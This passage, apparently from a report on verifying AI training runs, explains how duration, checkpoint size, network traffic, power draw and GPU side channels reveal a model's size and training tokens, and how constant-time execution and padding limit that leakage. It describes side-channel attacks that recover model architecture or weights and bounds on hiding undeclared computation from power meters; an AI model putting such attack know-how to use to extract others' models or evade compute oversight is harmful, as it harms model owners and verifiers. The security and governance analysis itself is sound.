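One copy of the model in the example needs at least 20 H100s. If the prover spreads each copy over 32 chips, the 512 chips hold 16 copies. The model data then takes up 25.6 terabytes in total, and an observer who thought this was a single copy would infer 1.6 trillion parameters. If the prover instead shards one copy across all 512 chips, each chip holds only 3.1 gigabytes of model data, and activations probably take up most of the memory in use.

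### The length of the checkpoint

The starting checkpoint gives a cleaner estimate. It has to contain the master weights and both moments, which take 12 bytes per parameter. It can omit the 16-bit weights, which the software can recreate by rounding the master weights, and the gradients, which are computed anew in the first step. In the example, loading the checkpoint moves about 1.2 terabytes. Anyone who can see the length of the file can divide it by 12 to estimate the number of parameters, without accounting for activations, fragmentation or the number of copies.

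The job also loads other data, but this makes the estimate only slightly less accurate. The 100 batches contain 800 million tokens, which take up 3.2 gigabytes at 4 bytes each, or 0.3 percent of the checkpoint. The prover also has to supply its claimed result. If that is also a full checkpoint, the total doubles, but the protocol would specify this, so the observer would know to halve the total.

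The number format remains uncertain. With 16-bit moments, a checkpoint needs only 8 bytes per parameter, so 1.2 terabytes could also mean 150 billion parameters. An observer can determine the format from memory use, because a single copy of the model data is 1.33 times the size of the checkpoint if the moments are 32-bit and 1.5 times if they are 16-bit. To tell these apart, the observer needs to know the memory use to within about 6 percent.

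An observer who sees the file's exact length in bytes could work out N almost to the last parameter, whereas the best timing in the example only placed it between 95 and 108 billion. Probably only a few combinations of layer count, layer width and vocabulary size would fit that length.

### Why encryption does not hide length

Encrypting the checkpoint would not hide its size. Standard encryption replaces each byte with one that looks random and adds a few bytes per packet or file so that the recipient can detect tampering. A 1.2-terabyte checkpoint is therefore still about 1.2 terabytes after encryption. To hide the size, the sender has to add dummy data.

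Confidential computing also lets an eavesdropper count packets and see when they pass. Jain and colleagues explain that on recent Nvidia chips it encrypts data moving between the processor and the GPU and over the NVLink connections that join GPUs directly. It restricts access to the GPU's own memory without encrypting the contents, and it does not cover the ordinary network between racks. Where it applies, the encryption stops an eavesdropper from reading the weights in transit. This protects against attacks like the earlier Hermes, which reconstructed entire neural networks from unencrypted packets between processor and GPU.

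Memory access patterns can reveal a good deal about small models. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes work on special-purpose chips for convolutional networks, which are mostly used to process images. Researchers recovered the architecture and parameters of encrypted models from the pattern of memory accesses alone.

### Traffic from averaging gradients

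During training, the volume of traffic gives another estimate of N. Each copy of the model computes gradients from its own share of the batch. Before the optimiser updates the weights, the copies must average their gradients, usually with an operation called an *all-reduce*.

In a *ring* all-reduce, the R copies form a circle and cut their gradients into R equal pieces. In each round, every copy sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values. After R − 1 rounds, each copy holds the complete sum for one piece. The finished pieces then travel around the circle for another R − 1 rounds, until every copy has all of them. Each round moves 1/R of the gradient. If a gradient takes g bytes per parameter, each copy therefore sends

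$$V = 2 \cdot \frac{R-1}{R} \cdot gN$$

bytes per step. Mehta (2026), in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning*, works this out for 70 billion parameters, 8 devices and 2-byte gradients, and gets 245 gigabytes per device. In the running example the gradient is 0.2 terabytes, so each of the 16 copies sends 0.375 terabytes per step. With many more copies, this would approach 0.4.

The observer can solve for N without knowing the batch size, because there is one gradient value per parameter no matter how many tokens contributed to it. The number of copies makes little difference once there are more than a few. In the example, an observer who assumed that V was exactly twice the gradient size would estimate 94 billion parameters. A mistake about the number format causes a larger error, since software that averages gradients in 32 bits sends twice as much data as software that uses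 16. Averaging over the job's 100 steps reduces random measurement noise but does not correct a wrong assumption about the format.

### Other ways of dividing the work

*The Life of a Token* (2026), a study of the network traffic that language models generate, describes two methods besides data parallelism. *Tensor parallelism* splits the calculations within each layer across several chips, and *pipeline parallelism* puts successive groups of layers on different chips. Developers of large models often combine all three. In the example, the 32 chips that hold one copy of the model could be four servers of eight chips each, with tensor parallelism inside each server and a four-stage pipeline across the servers.

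Some of the resulting traffic depends on the model's shape. In a standard model with L layers of width H, Mehta gives the parameter count as approximately

$$N \approx 12LH^2$$

An observer who can determine a model's number of layers L and width H can estimate its parameter count as N ≈ 12LH², without measuring total memory use or communication volume. Attention contributes 4H² parameters per layer and the rest of the layer contributes 8H², so models that use other proportions within a layer need a different constant. The example model might have 84 layers of width 10,000, which gives 101 billion parameters. The formula leaves out the table that converts tokens into numbers, which accounts for 1 to 2 percent of a model of 70 billion parameters.

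**Sharded training.** Sharding the master weights, moments and gradients does not change the volume of traffic, according to Rajbhandari and colleagues. The devices need only half of the all-reduce to combine their gradients, but they then send each other the updated weights, which takes the same amount of traffic. For sharded training, Mehta counts only the gradient traffic, so an observer who used his figure would estimate twice the true number of parameters.

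If the devices shard the 16-bit weights as well, they must collect each layer's weights just before using them, once in the forward pass and again in the backward pass. This raises the volume to three times the size of the weights, or 0.6 terabytes per chip per step in the example. If the devices process the batch in several pieces, they must collect the weights again for each piece. With four pieces, the volume would be three times as high if the devices combine their gradients only at the end, or four times as high if they combine them after each piece.

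The size and number of bursts in this traffic can reveal the model's width and number of layers. A layer of width H has 12H² parameters, so collecting it at 2 bytes per parameter moves 24H² bytes. In the example, an observer would see 84 bursts of 2.4 gigabytes in each forward pass and infer 84 layers of width 10,000. The width is proportional to the square root of the burst size, so a 10 percent error in the size causes only a 5 percent error in the width. But the software may collect several layers at once or split the data into buffers of constant size, as ZeRO does for some operations. This makes it harder to tell where one layer ends and the next begins, but doesn't change the total traffic.

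**Tensor parallelism.** Rajbhandari and colleagues also analyse Megatron-LM, a program that trains models with tensor parallelism. If it recomputes activations, the chips perform six all-reduces per layer, each covering H numbers for every token in the current piece of the batch. An observer can work out the layer count from the number of traffic bursts, and the width multiplied by the number of tokens from their size. In the example, each chip handles 21 layers and so performs 126 all-reduces per piece. If a piece is one sequence of 4,096 tokens, each all-reduce covers 82 megabytes of data.

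Over a whole step, this adds up to about 2.5 terabytes per chip, some 200 times the chip's share of the gradient-averaging traffic. When Rajbhandari and colleagues split a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers in this way, the chips achieved less than 5 percent of their peak rate. Developers therefore prefer to keep tensor parallelism inside one server, so most of its traffic never reaches the network between machines. An observer needs access to the links within the server to see that traffic.

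**Pipeline parallelism.** Each stage passes H numbers per token to the next stage and receives H gradient values back. At 2 bytes each, that is 4H bytes per token at each boundary between stages. In the example, each of the 16 copies processes 500,000 tokens per step and sends 20 gigabytes across each boundary. The observer learns the number of stages and the product of batch size and width, but needs another measurement to get N.

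| Method | Model data per chip | Traffic per step | What an observer can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 16N | About 4N for each copy | N |
| Master weights, moments and gradients sharded over R devices | 2N + 14N/R | About 4N per device | N |
| Everything sharded over R devices | 16N/R | About 6N per device, more if the batch is in pieces | N, and often L and H |
| Tensor parallelism over K chips | 16N/K | About 24THL per chip | L, and T × H |
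| Pipeline of K equal stages | 16N/K | 4TH at each boundary | T × H, and the number of stages |

All amounts are in bytes, and T is the number of tokens that one copy processes in a step.

An operator who doesn't know the method can probably identify it. *LLMPrism* (2025) describes a tool that helps cloud operators diagnose a customer's slow training job without looking inside it, using records of which machines exchanged data and when. In a test on five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, the tool correctly labeled every communicating pair of GPUs as data-parallel or pipeline-parallel from one minute of records. Without a step that removes noise, it mistook some data-parallel pairs for pipeline pairs. The test covered real language models on twice as many chips as the running example has. It did not try to estimate N, but the labels show which GPUs average gradients with each other, which would help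 an operator count the copies of the model and choose the right row of the table.

### Experiments on shared machines

Experiments on attackers with less access than the operator have used much smaller jobs. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied servers on which two customers use different GPUs but share main memory. They tested a workstation with two Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada GPUs and two servers with newer Blackwell GPUs. The attacker has no special privileges and only measures how long its own GPU takes to read from main memory. On the workstation, the attacker's reads took about 80 nanoseconds longer when the victim's GPU wrote 4 gigabytes per second to a large region of main memory than when it wrote at the same rate to a small region.

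The delay is a poor measure of how much memory the victim uses. A classifier choosing among five memory footprints was right 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing, and one observation gave 0.86 of a possible 2.32 bits of information. The delay stopped growing at about 24 megabytes. A verification job handles terabytes, so models of 50 billion and 200 billion parameters would both be far past that point, and the delay would not distinguish them.

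The delay is more useful for timing the victim. Song and colleagues ran language models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters that kept part of their data in main memory. The models were generating text, not training. When the attacker could tell where each answer began and ended, its estimates of answer length had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths. It found these boundaries in six of nine runs with the three larger models. Against a common production setup that made transfers to main memory in short bursts, the attacker did no better than chance.

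A neighbour on a shared server might therefore be able to time parts of a verification job, especially the copying of finished weights from the GPUs back to main memory. Loading the checkpoint would be harder to detect, because transfers to the GPUs had almost no effect on the attacker's reads. The method depends on the attacker and victim sharing a memory controller, the circuit that manages access to main memory. When the victim used a different controller on the same server, the delay fell from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3. An auditing environment that runs one prover's job at a time has no neighbours who could use this method.

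*NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) observed training, though of very small networks. The attacker shared NVLink connections with the victim on two older machines, one with eight P100 GPUs and one with eight V100s, and tried to recognise which of 18 programs the victim was running. Eight were molecular simulations, and the other ten were neural networks learning to classify handwritten digits.

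With two GPUs, the best classifier reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false identifications) of 97.8 percent. With eight GPUs, the best scores were 90.9 percent on the P100 machine and 85.4 percent on the V100 machine. These scores were based on both link delays and readings from the GPU's traffic counters. Without the counters, the eight-GPU scores fell to 82.3 and 73.4 percent.

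Choosing correctly among 18 known programs gives an attacker at most 4.2 bits, and Zhang and colleagues left the recovery of layer details to future work. For estimating N, the counters matter more than the classifier, because some of them recorded the bytes that all users' jobs sent over a link. That total is V in the all-reduce formula, so an attacker who could read it for a large training job might get N directly. Nvidia has released a driver update that can restrict access to the counters. However, on Google's cloud the attacker could install an older driver in its own virtual machine, and picked up traces of a neighbouring virtual machine's activity through an NVLink connection that neither machine was using. Zhang and colleagues did not test the newer generations of NVLink, including the one in the H100.

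Jain and colleagues developed CloakLM, software that protects the weights of a model in use from someone who can copy the GPU's memory or tap its connection to the processor. It loads the layers in random order, scatters their contents across the GPU's memory, and fills the connection with meaningless traffic. The researchers tested it on Nvidia L40S GPUs running inference with models of 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters. They could reassemble 11 gigabytes of an unprotected model from a copy of the memory in about eight hours, but could not reassemble even 64 megabytes in the same time when CloakLM was running.

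CloakLM does little to hide a model's size. It does not change how much memory the model occupies, and Jain and colleagues assume that the attacker already knows the architecture. Rearranging the memory takes 1.5 to 3 seconds and has no measurable effect on inference speed afterwards, but the meaningless traffic slows down loading, which gives an observer something else to time. It added 9.1 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter model and 35.5 seconds for the 30-billion-parameter model, or a little over a second per billion parameters.

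### Combining the readings

The operator of a shared cluster can combine several of these readings with the duration of the job. In the example, the checkpoint gives N, and the duration formula gives NB. Dividing NB by N gives the batch size, and multiplying the batch size by the number of steps gives the total number of training tokens. If the number of hashes reveals that the run had 1.25 million steps, the operator calculates

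$$B = \frac{NB}{N} = \frac{8 \times 10^{17}}{10^{11}} = 8 \text{ million}, \qquad 8 \text{ million} \times 1.25 \text{ million} = 10 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

The relative error in B combines the errors in utilisation and N. The total token count has the same relative error, because the step count is exact. The first two rows of the table include a margin of 5 percent either way for data that the operator can't separate from the checkpoint.

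| What the operator assumes | N | Batch size | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 bytes per parameter, utilisation of 38–43% | 95–105 billion | 7.2–9.1 million | 9.0–11.3 trillion |
| 12 bytes per parameter, utilisation of 30–50% | 95–105 billion | 5.7–10.5 million | 7.1–13.2 trillion |
| 8 bytes per parameter (wrong), utilisation of 40% | 150 billion | 5.3 million | 6.7 trillion |

If the estimate of N is too high, the estimated number of tokens is too low by the same factor, so even the operator in the last row would get the total computation right.

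The operator may be able to avoid the utilisation error by measuring the size of the training data that the job loads. Each token usually takes up 2 or 4 bytes, depending on the vocabulary size. If the 100 batches come to 3.2 gigabytes, the batch size B is either 8 million or 16 million tokens, and the duration only has to be accurate enough to choose between them. The first two rows of the table both rule out 16 million, so the operator learns that B is 8 million and that the model trained on 10 trillion tokens.

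The length of the data is even more useful with mixture-of-experts models. Their checkpoints contain all the parameters, but the duration depends only on the active ones. Dividing NB by the total parameter count from the checkpoint therefore gives too small a batch size, by a factor of 21 for Reflection AI's Beam. An operator who gets the batch size B from the length of the data can instead divide NB by B to find the active parameter count. The total comes from the size of the checkpoint, which for Beam is about 6 terabytes at 12 bytes per parameter.

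## Estimating workload from power draw

A power meter outside the sealed environment can measure the power drawn by all the chips inside it. The total energy a job uses depends on how many operations it performs, so measuring that energy can replace the guess about utilisation that limits the accuracy of estimates from duration. Power also rises and falls within each training step, so a fast enough meter can show individual steps.

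### From joules to parameters

Each operation makes transistors switch, and each switch costs a little energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write a machine's power draw as

$$P = rF + P_0$$

Here P is power (in the duration formula it stood for a chip's peak rate), F is the number of operations per second and r is the energy per operation. The overhead P₀ is the power the machine uses for everything else, such as cooling, input and output, and current leaking through idle transistors.

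A job of k steps performs 6NBk operations. If it lasts t seconds and uses energy E in total, the observer can solve for the parameter count:

$$N = \frac{E - P_0 t}{6 B k \, r}$$

Suppose each of the 512 H100s in the example draws 600 watts on average, of which 100 watts is overhead. The 40-minute job then uses about 200 kilowatt-hours. Subtracting the overhead and dividing by the job's 4.8 × 10²⁰ operations gives an r of 1.26 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. An observer who knew r, the overhead and the batch size could work backwards from the energy use to find that the model has 100 billion parameters.

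Like duration, energy gives only the product NB if the observer doesn't know the batch size. But the energy formula doesn't include utilisation. If the chips spend half their time waiting, the job takes longer and uses more overhead energy, but the operations themselves use about the same amount. The estimate is difficult because r varies.

### Why energy does not fix the number of operations

The energy per operation follows from the standard formula for the power that a switching circuit uses, αcV²f. In this formula c is the capacitance of the circuit (how much charge it takes to switch it), α is the fraction of it that switches in each clock cycle, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. A chip that completes n operations per cycle performs F = nf operations per second, so

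$$r = \frac{\alpha c V^2}{n}$$

The clock frequency cancels out because a faster clock raises the power and the operation rate in the same proportion. It still matters indirectly, since chips usually need a higher voltage to run faster.

Kimpson and colleagues measured r on an Nvidia A100 by multiplying large matrices in 60 combinations of number format, input values and data location. Multiplying 8-bit integers that were all zero used the least energy, 0.786 picojoules per operation. Multiplying 32-bit numbers chosen to make the circuits switch as much as possible used the most, 19.5 picojoules per operation.

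| Factor | Effect on the energy per operation | Highest r divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | Wider numbers need more circuitry | 13.5 |
| Operand values | Zeros make few transistors switch | 1.88 |
| Data movement | Fetching numbers from further away costs more | 1.04 |
| Voltage | Energy grows with the square of the voltage | About 1.5 (assumed, not measured) |

Data movement made little difference because matrix multiplication performs many operations on each number it fetches. Kimpson and colleagues expect a much larger effect in software that does little arithmetic per byte, since accessing main memory uses about a hundred times as much energy as accessing on-chip memory.

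If r were equally uncertain on the example's H100s, the same 200 kilowatt-hours would fit any model from 6 to 161 billion parameters. Knowing that the job uses 16-bit arithmetic narrows this range considerably. On the A100, r for 16-bit numbers ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, which would put the example model between 58 and 115 billion parameters. That reveals 3.7 bits, slightly less than an observer would learn from timing the job if they knew only that utilisation was between 30 and 50 percent.

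The researchers also confirmed the ambiguity directly, with pairs of runs that used the same total energy. In each pair, one run multiplied matrices whose values took more energy to process. The other did the same number of multiplications on values that took less energy, and used the energy saved for extra 8-bit operations. The extra work was between 19 and 41 percent of what the chip could have done in the whole period at its peak 16-bit rate.

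### The bound on undeclared computation

Kimpson and colleagues were asking how much undeclared work an operator could run without the meter giving it away. Suppose the declared work takes up a fraction h of the machine's capacity. The verifier has to accept any energy total that this work could honestly have used, up to the highest plausible r and overhead. If the work actually ran at the lowest r and overhead, the difference is available for undeclared operations. The undeclared work must also fit into the remaining machine time, although it may run γ times as fast if it uses a different number format. The largest amount that the meter cannot rule out, as a fraction of the machine's capacity, is therefore

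$$\beta(h) = \min\left[\frac{h\,(r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}}) + \Delta P_0 / F_{\max}}{r_{\text{undeclared}}},\; \gamma(1-h)\right]$$

where ΔP₀ is the uncertainty in the overhead and F_max is the chip's peak rate in the declared format.

For 16-bit declared work on an A100, r ranges from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, the overhead is uncertain by 41.2 watts, and the peak rate is 312 trillion operations per second. Undeclared operations use the least energy in 8-bit arithmetic, at 0.51 picojoules each, and run twice as fast. The two limits meet at h = 0.42, where β is 1.16. β can exceed 1 because its unit is the number of 16-bit operations the chip can do in a full period, and the chip can do more 8-bit operations in that time.

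The bound falls as the verifier learns or assumes more. Each row of this table keeps the conditions of the rows above it:

| Added condition | Largest undeclared computation, as a fraction of capacity |
|---|---|
| The verifier has the power reading and has checked the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| It can re-execute the declared work, and knows the clock speed and data location | 0.34 |
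| Undeclared work costs at least as much per operation as a transformer block that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
| The chip is never in its coldest idle state during the measurement | 0.059 |

To reach the second row, a verifier must know the prover's clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues write that no method of establishing it is ready for use. Without it, a verifier who can re-execute the work is stuck at about 1. The row also assumes that r on the verifier's chips matches r on the prover's to within 0.05 picojoules. Measurements on three more A100s agreed to within 2 to 3 percent, but the researchers didn't compare different chip models. They took all their readings from the energy counter on the chip. A meter on the supply cable would also register cooling and losses in power conversion, which would increase the uncertainty.

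### What changes in an agreed job

These figures bound undeclared computation, and applying them to leakage is an inference. The bound is loose because the operator can choose the number format, operand values and clock speed. The prover has far less choice in an honest verification job. Both sides know the type of chip and the software, which together determine the number format and most of the data movement. If the protocol also fixes the clock speed, the main unknowns are the operand values and the overhead. An observer can then measure r by running a model of known size with the same software on the same type of chip.

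The observer still can't read 0.059 as a 6 percent error in N, because the study's verifier re-executes the declared work with the original data, while an outside observer doesn't have the weights and must use a substitute model. Even a substitute of similar design could have a different r. Kimpson and colleagues measured two configurations of a transformer block, the repeated unit of a language model, that differed in how much of the work was attention. One used 2.54 picojoules per operation and the other 3.21, or 26 percent more.

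A well-chosen substitute might give a much better estimate. If the observer knew r to within 3 percent and the overhead to within 20 watts per chip, the combined error in the example would be at most about 7 percent. The observer could then place the model between 93 and 107 billion parameters, which is about as precise as the best timing estimate. The observer could also check the two estimates against each other, since the timing estimate depends on utilisation and the power estimate depends on r.

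Some evidence that calibration works comes from a very small machine, the Jetson Orin Nano, an Nvidia single-board computer that draws at most 25 watts. An experimental estimator takes the measured energy, subtracts idle consumption, a fixed overhead and the energy used to move data to and from memory, and divides the remainder by a calibrated energy per operation. The test split 21 small training workloads at random 200 times, each time using 14 for calibration and seven for evaluation. The average error in the number of operations was 4.5 percent, but 59 percent of the splits contained at least one estimate off by more than 10 percent.

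The Jetson workloads all used 32-bit arithmetic and random tokens on a single GPU. The estimator also used memory-controller activity, which a meter on the supply cable cannot measure. The estimator's accuracy on 512 data-centre chips could be quite different.

### The rhythm of training steps

When many chips train one model, they draw a lot of power while computing each step and less while communicating to average their gradients. This cycle repeats once per step, so an observer can measure its length to get the step time, then use the duration formula to calculate NB without correcting for start-up. Counting the cycles gives the number of steps in the job. If the same meter covered the original training run, the observer could count all 1.25 million steps, even if the prover had kept the number of checkpoints secret.

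*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) used only simulated power traces to test whether a meter for a whole facility could detect the rhythm of a training run's power draw. The simulated run takes between 0.5 and 1.5 steps per second, and its power draw falls by about 30 percent of its peak during the communication phase. The facility also runs four smaller training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs in the background.

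The rhythm of a real training run drifts, because every step waits for the slowest chip and hardware can slow down for seconds or hours. The researchers therefore used a method from passive sonar. It cuts a five-minute trace into overlapping 16-second frames, measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency in each frame, and searches for a strong frequency that changes only slowly from one frame to the next. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it detected at least 96 percent of training runs at every level of drift they tried. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent of runs without drift, but only 23 percent when the rhythm drifted by 0.4 cycles per second.

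The meter has to take at least two readings per second and average each over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second nearly erases a rhythm of one cycle per second, because each reading covers both a high and a low phase. Taking too few readings can also give a false step time. At one reading per second, a rhythm of 0.9 cycles per second looks like 0.1 cycles per second, so a step of 1.1 seconds appears to take ten seconds.

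Kimpson and colleagues measured how often the method detects training, but not how accurately it recovers the step time. Frames of 16 seconds can separate frequencies about 0.06 cycles per second apart, which would give the time of a one-second step to within roughly 3 percent. If the steps keep a steady rhythm, longer frames would give a better estimate.

Each step in the example takes 24 seconds, which is about 0.04 cycles per second, far below the range of 0.3 to 1.7 that the researchers searched. The observer would have to search lower frequencies and use longer frames. In principle, slightly more than two readings per step are enough to capture a cycle this slow, but the low-power phase may be very short. Each chip in the example sends about 12 gigabytes to average the gradients, which takes a quarter of a second at a common network speed of 50 gigabytes per second. Such a short dip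 would barely show in a ten-second average, so the observer would still want several readings per second. Many training programs also communicate while they compute, which makes the dip shallower.

### Readings from a single chip

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 and recorded five-second traces at 10 million readings per second. The 930 traces covered 17 language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters, each in training and in inference, and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy on models absent from its training data. Most of the useful signal was below 20 kHz, so keeping only one reading in 256 barely reduced accuracy.

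That result is of limited use to an observer of a verification job, who already knows that the job is training. Its information about the phases within a step may matter more. The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update, when the chip changes the weights. Memory speed limits this phase, so the arithmetic units are mostly idle and the power dips briefly.

The length of that dip could reveal N separately from B, although Gargiulo and Kulp did not try to measure model size. With mixed precision and the Adam optimiser, the update reads and writes about 28 bytes per parameter, however many tokens were in the batch. Each H100 in the example can move 3.35 terabytes per second to and from its memory. The update would therefore take about 26 milliseconds if each copy of the model is spread over 32 chips, or about 1.6 milliseconds if a single copy is sharded across all 512. A fast probe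 could resolve either, but a facility meter with two readings per second could not. The observer would also have to know how the model was sharded and distinguish the update from the communication pause just before it.

The probe responds only to changes in current, so it cannot measure total energy. Gargiulo and Kulp also tested it on only one GPU. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same kind of probe on an H200 running a model of 168 million parameters and found that the signal also varies from day to day. A detector trained to recognise text generation on about four minutes of one recording missed 29 percent of the windows from other days and 11 percent of those from the rest of the same recording. A detector fitted to several kinds of work, with recordings from several days, rejected only 5 of 850 windows of text generation. An observer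 who calibrates on a substitute model should therefore do so more than once.

Less frequent readings are often sufficient to recognise training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took readings once per second from nine counters that Nvidia GPUs report to software, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Across 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It was at least 99.4 percent accurate on each GPU type when fitted only to data from the other eight.

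Rahman and Tajdari's method works only if the operator cannot falsify the counters, which is a serious problem for a verifier who distrusts the operator. A commercial cloud operator spying on the prover does not have this problem, because it can trust its own readings. But it would learn more about N from the memory counter than from the power counter.

*Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to recovering a model's design. It recorded the power and temperature of an Nvidia A40 about seven times per second during inference, using a standard Nvidia tool that needs no administrator rights. Nvidia lets several customers share one GPU by dividing its computing units and memory among them, but the power and temperature sensors cover the whole chip, so one customer's readings also reflect the others' work.

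The researchers built nine transformers with 6 to 48 layers and 8 to 32 attention heads (parallel units that compare tokens), and recorded 100 two-minute traces of each. Their classifier identified the number of heads every time and, given that number, identified the number of layers with 96.25 to 100 percent accuracy. For eight published language models from four families, it picked the right family 89 percent of the time on average. The average was almost the same when the GPU was also multiplying matrices for another process.

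The number of layers and attention heads may be enough to estimate a model's parameter count, N. In seven of the eight published language models, the layer width is 64 times the number of heads. An observer who knows that a developer follows such a convention can calculate the width from the number of heads, then estimate N from the width and the number of layers.

The accuracy figures apply only when the model is one of a known set of candidates. Identifying one of nine models reveals at most 3.2 bits, and a classifier of this kind would label an unfamiliar model as whichever candidate it most resembled. Chaudhuri and colleagues also let the GPU cool to 28 °C before each recording, and they studied inference on one chip rather than training on hundreds. When they reported the problem, Nvidia replied that customers should disable these readings for security-sensitive uses such as confidential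 computing and shared GPUs.

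## Constant-time execution

A verification job's duration, memory use, network traffic and power draw depend mainly on its size, but can also depend on the values it processes. For example, two 100-step segments of the same training run use the same model and number of tokens, but one may take longer because of the text in its batches. *Constant-time execution* means running a job so that its duration and pattern of memory accesses do not depend on secret values.

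Constant-time execution hides the values in a computation but not its size. A constant-time job still takes about twice as long for a model with 200 billion parameters as for one with 100 billion, so an observer can still make all the estimates in the previous sections. Hiding the size also requires padding, which relies on constant-time execution because the prover can pad every job to the same duration only if it knows the longest time a job can take.

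### Three rules from cryptography

Cryptographers developed the technique because a program that encrypts data can reveal its secret key through its timing. Constant-time code follows three rules:

1. It never branches on a secret, because the two branches may take different amounts of time.
2. It never uses a secret as a memory address, because recently used data loads faster and other programs can sometimes detect which data that was.
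3. It never passes a secret to an instruction whose duration depends on its inputs, as division does on many processors.

ElAtali, Gülmez and colleagues (2025), in *BLACKOUT*, call code *data-oblivious* if it follows the first two rules. Constant-time code needs the third as well.

To avoid a branch, a program can calculate both possible results, a and b, and then select one with a secret bit m:

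$$x = m\,a + (1 - m)\,b$$

To avoid branching on a secret, a program can run both branches and keep only the result it needs, which takes as long as both branches together. To avoid reading from an address that depends on a secret, it can read a whole table and keep only the entry it needs. The programmer also has to check the compiled program, because a compiler may turn branch-free code back into code with a branch. ElAtali and colleagues point out that such mistakes cause no crash or wrong result, so developers may not notice them until somebody exploits them.

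Constant-time rules are only part of the solution here, because they don't hide sizes. Cryptographers can usually ignore sizes because key lengths are public, but in a verification job the sizes are secret.

### A training step, part by part

Most of a training step is already constant-time. Dense matrix products of fixed shape, gradient averaging and the Adam update perform the same arithmetic operations whatever the values are. The exception is software or hardware that skips multiplications by zero. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack that predicted a network's outputs from the time this saved, so a prover should turn such optimisations off.

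The other parts need changes:

| Part of the step | What depends on the data | Remedy | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert routing | Number of tokens that each expert processes | Fixed capacity, filled up with dummy tokens | 25% more expert arithmetic at 1.25 times the average load |
| Documents of different lengths | Tokens per step and work in attention | Packed sequences, with attention computed in full | Up to 3% at 4,000 tokens, far more with long contexts |
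| Numerical overflow | Whether the weights change | Compute every update, then select the old or new weights | Milliseconds per skipped update |
| Activation functions | Which branch the code takes | Branch-free versions | Depends on the function |
| Token lookup | Memory address | Multiply by the whole table | About 1% |
| Data loading | Time to decompress and tokenise text | Prepare fixed-size records before the job | Preparation time and storage |

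The prover can't always wait until the verifier asks for a check to add these remedies. The re-run has to reproduce the original weights, so any remedy that changes the arithmetic must have been used in the original training too. If the results have to match bit for bit, a remedy added later can't even change the order of additions.

Expert routing is the hardest part to fix. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called a router chooses a few experts for each token, so some experts receive more tokens than others. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes training software from the Allen Institute for AI that originally copied the number of tokens per expert from the GPU to the CPU. An operator could at least have timed the resulting pauses. The new version keeps these counts on the GPU, a change made for speed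 that also removes this leak.

The experts' workloads still differ. If the experts are on different chips, the chip with the most tokens finishes last and the others wait for it, so the duration depends on the routing. With a fixed capacity, every expert processes the same number of rows, and dummy tokens fill the empty ones. Suppose a layer has 128 experts and uses four for each token. Each expert receives one token in 32 on average. A capacity 25 percent above this average adds 25 percent to the experts' arithmetic, but the software has to drop any tokens that don't fit. No token would ever be dropped if each expert had room for all of them, but this would multiply the experts' arithmetic by 32.

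Developers add a penalty during training to balance the load across experts, but a prover can't rely on it to keep each expert's load within a small capacity. In one run, Tao and colleagues saw the penalty fall while the imbalance grew.

Packing joins documents of different lengths end to end and cuts the result into full sequences, so every training step processes the same number of tokens. Padding every document to 4,096 tokens would also do this, but it would quadruple the work if the average document had about 1,000. With packing, the running time of attention can still reveal document lengths if the software skips comparisons between tokens in different documents. The software can instead compute these comparisons and discard the results, which adds little work unless the sequences are very long.

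A gradient overflows when it exceeds the largest number that its 16-bit format can hold. Training software commonly responds by skipping the update, which shortens the step and removes the dip in power that Gargiulo and Kulp used to recognise training. To hide this, the program can compute the update anyway and then keep the old weights. It has to select them by copying bits, because the formula above fails when infinity is multiplied by zero, which does not give zero in floating-point arithmetic. Computing the unwanted update adds at most 26 milliseconds to the example's 24-second step.

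Token lookup breaks the second rule because the first layer uses each token's number as an address in a table. The prover can instead multiply the whole table by a list of zeros with a single one at the token's position. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a width of 10,000, the table has 1.28 billion entries. Using all of them in the forward pass and the gradient calculation takes about 5 billion operations per token, a little under 1 percent of the example's 600 billion. Data loading is simpler. The 100 batches total only 3.2 gigabytes, so the prover can tokenise them in advance and load them into memory before the first step.

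### Weights recovered through activation functions

Activation functions are simple formulas a network applies between matrix products. Many use the exponential function, which standard software libraries often compute with separate branches for very large and very small inputs. Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, used these branches to recover weights from inside an enclave built with Intel SGX, a form of confidential computing that isolates a single program.

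Their attacker controls the operating system, interrupts the enclave after every instruction and records which memory pages it uses. The attacker also chooses the network's inputs. In a simplified case with one input x, a neuron passes wx + b to its activation function, where w is a weight and b is a constant called the bias. The attacker varies x until the code switches branches, which shows that wx + b has reached a known threshold T₁. If this happens at x₁, and a second switch at x₂ corresponds to a threshold T₂, then

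$$w = \frac{T_2 - T_1}{x_2 - x_1}$$

and the attacker can calculate b from either switch. On a network with 11 inputs, Spielman and colleagues recovered all the weights and biases of the first layer with an average error below 1 percent, using about 20 queries per weight. They recovered values from deeper layers only partially and under specific conditions.

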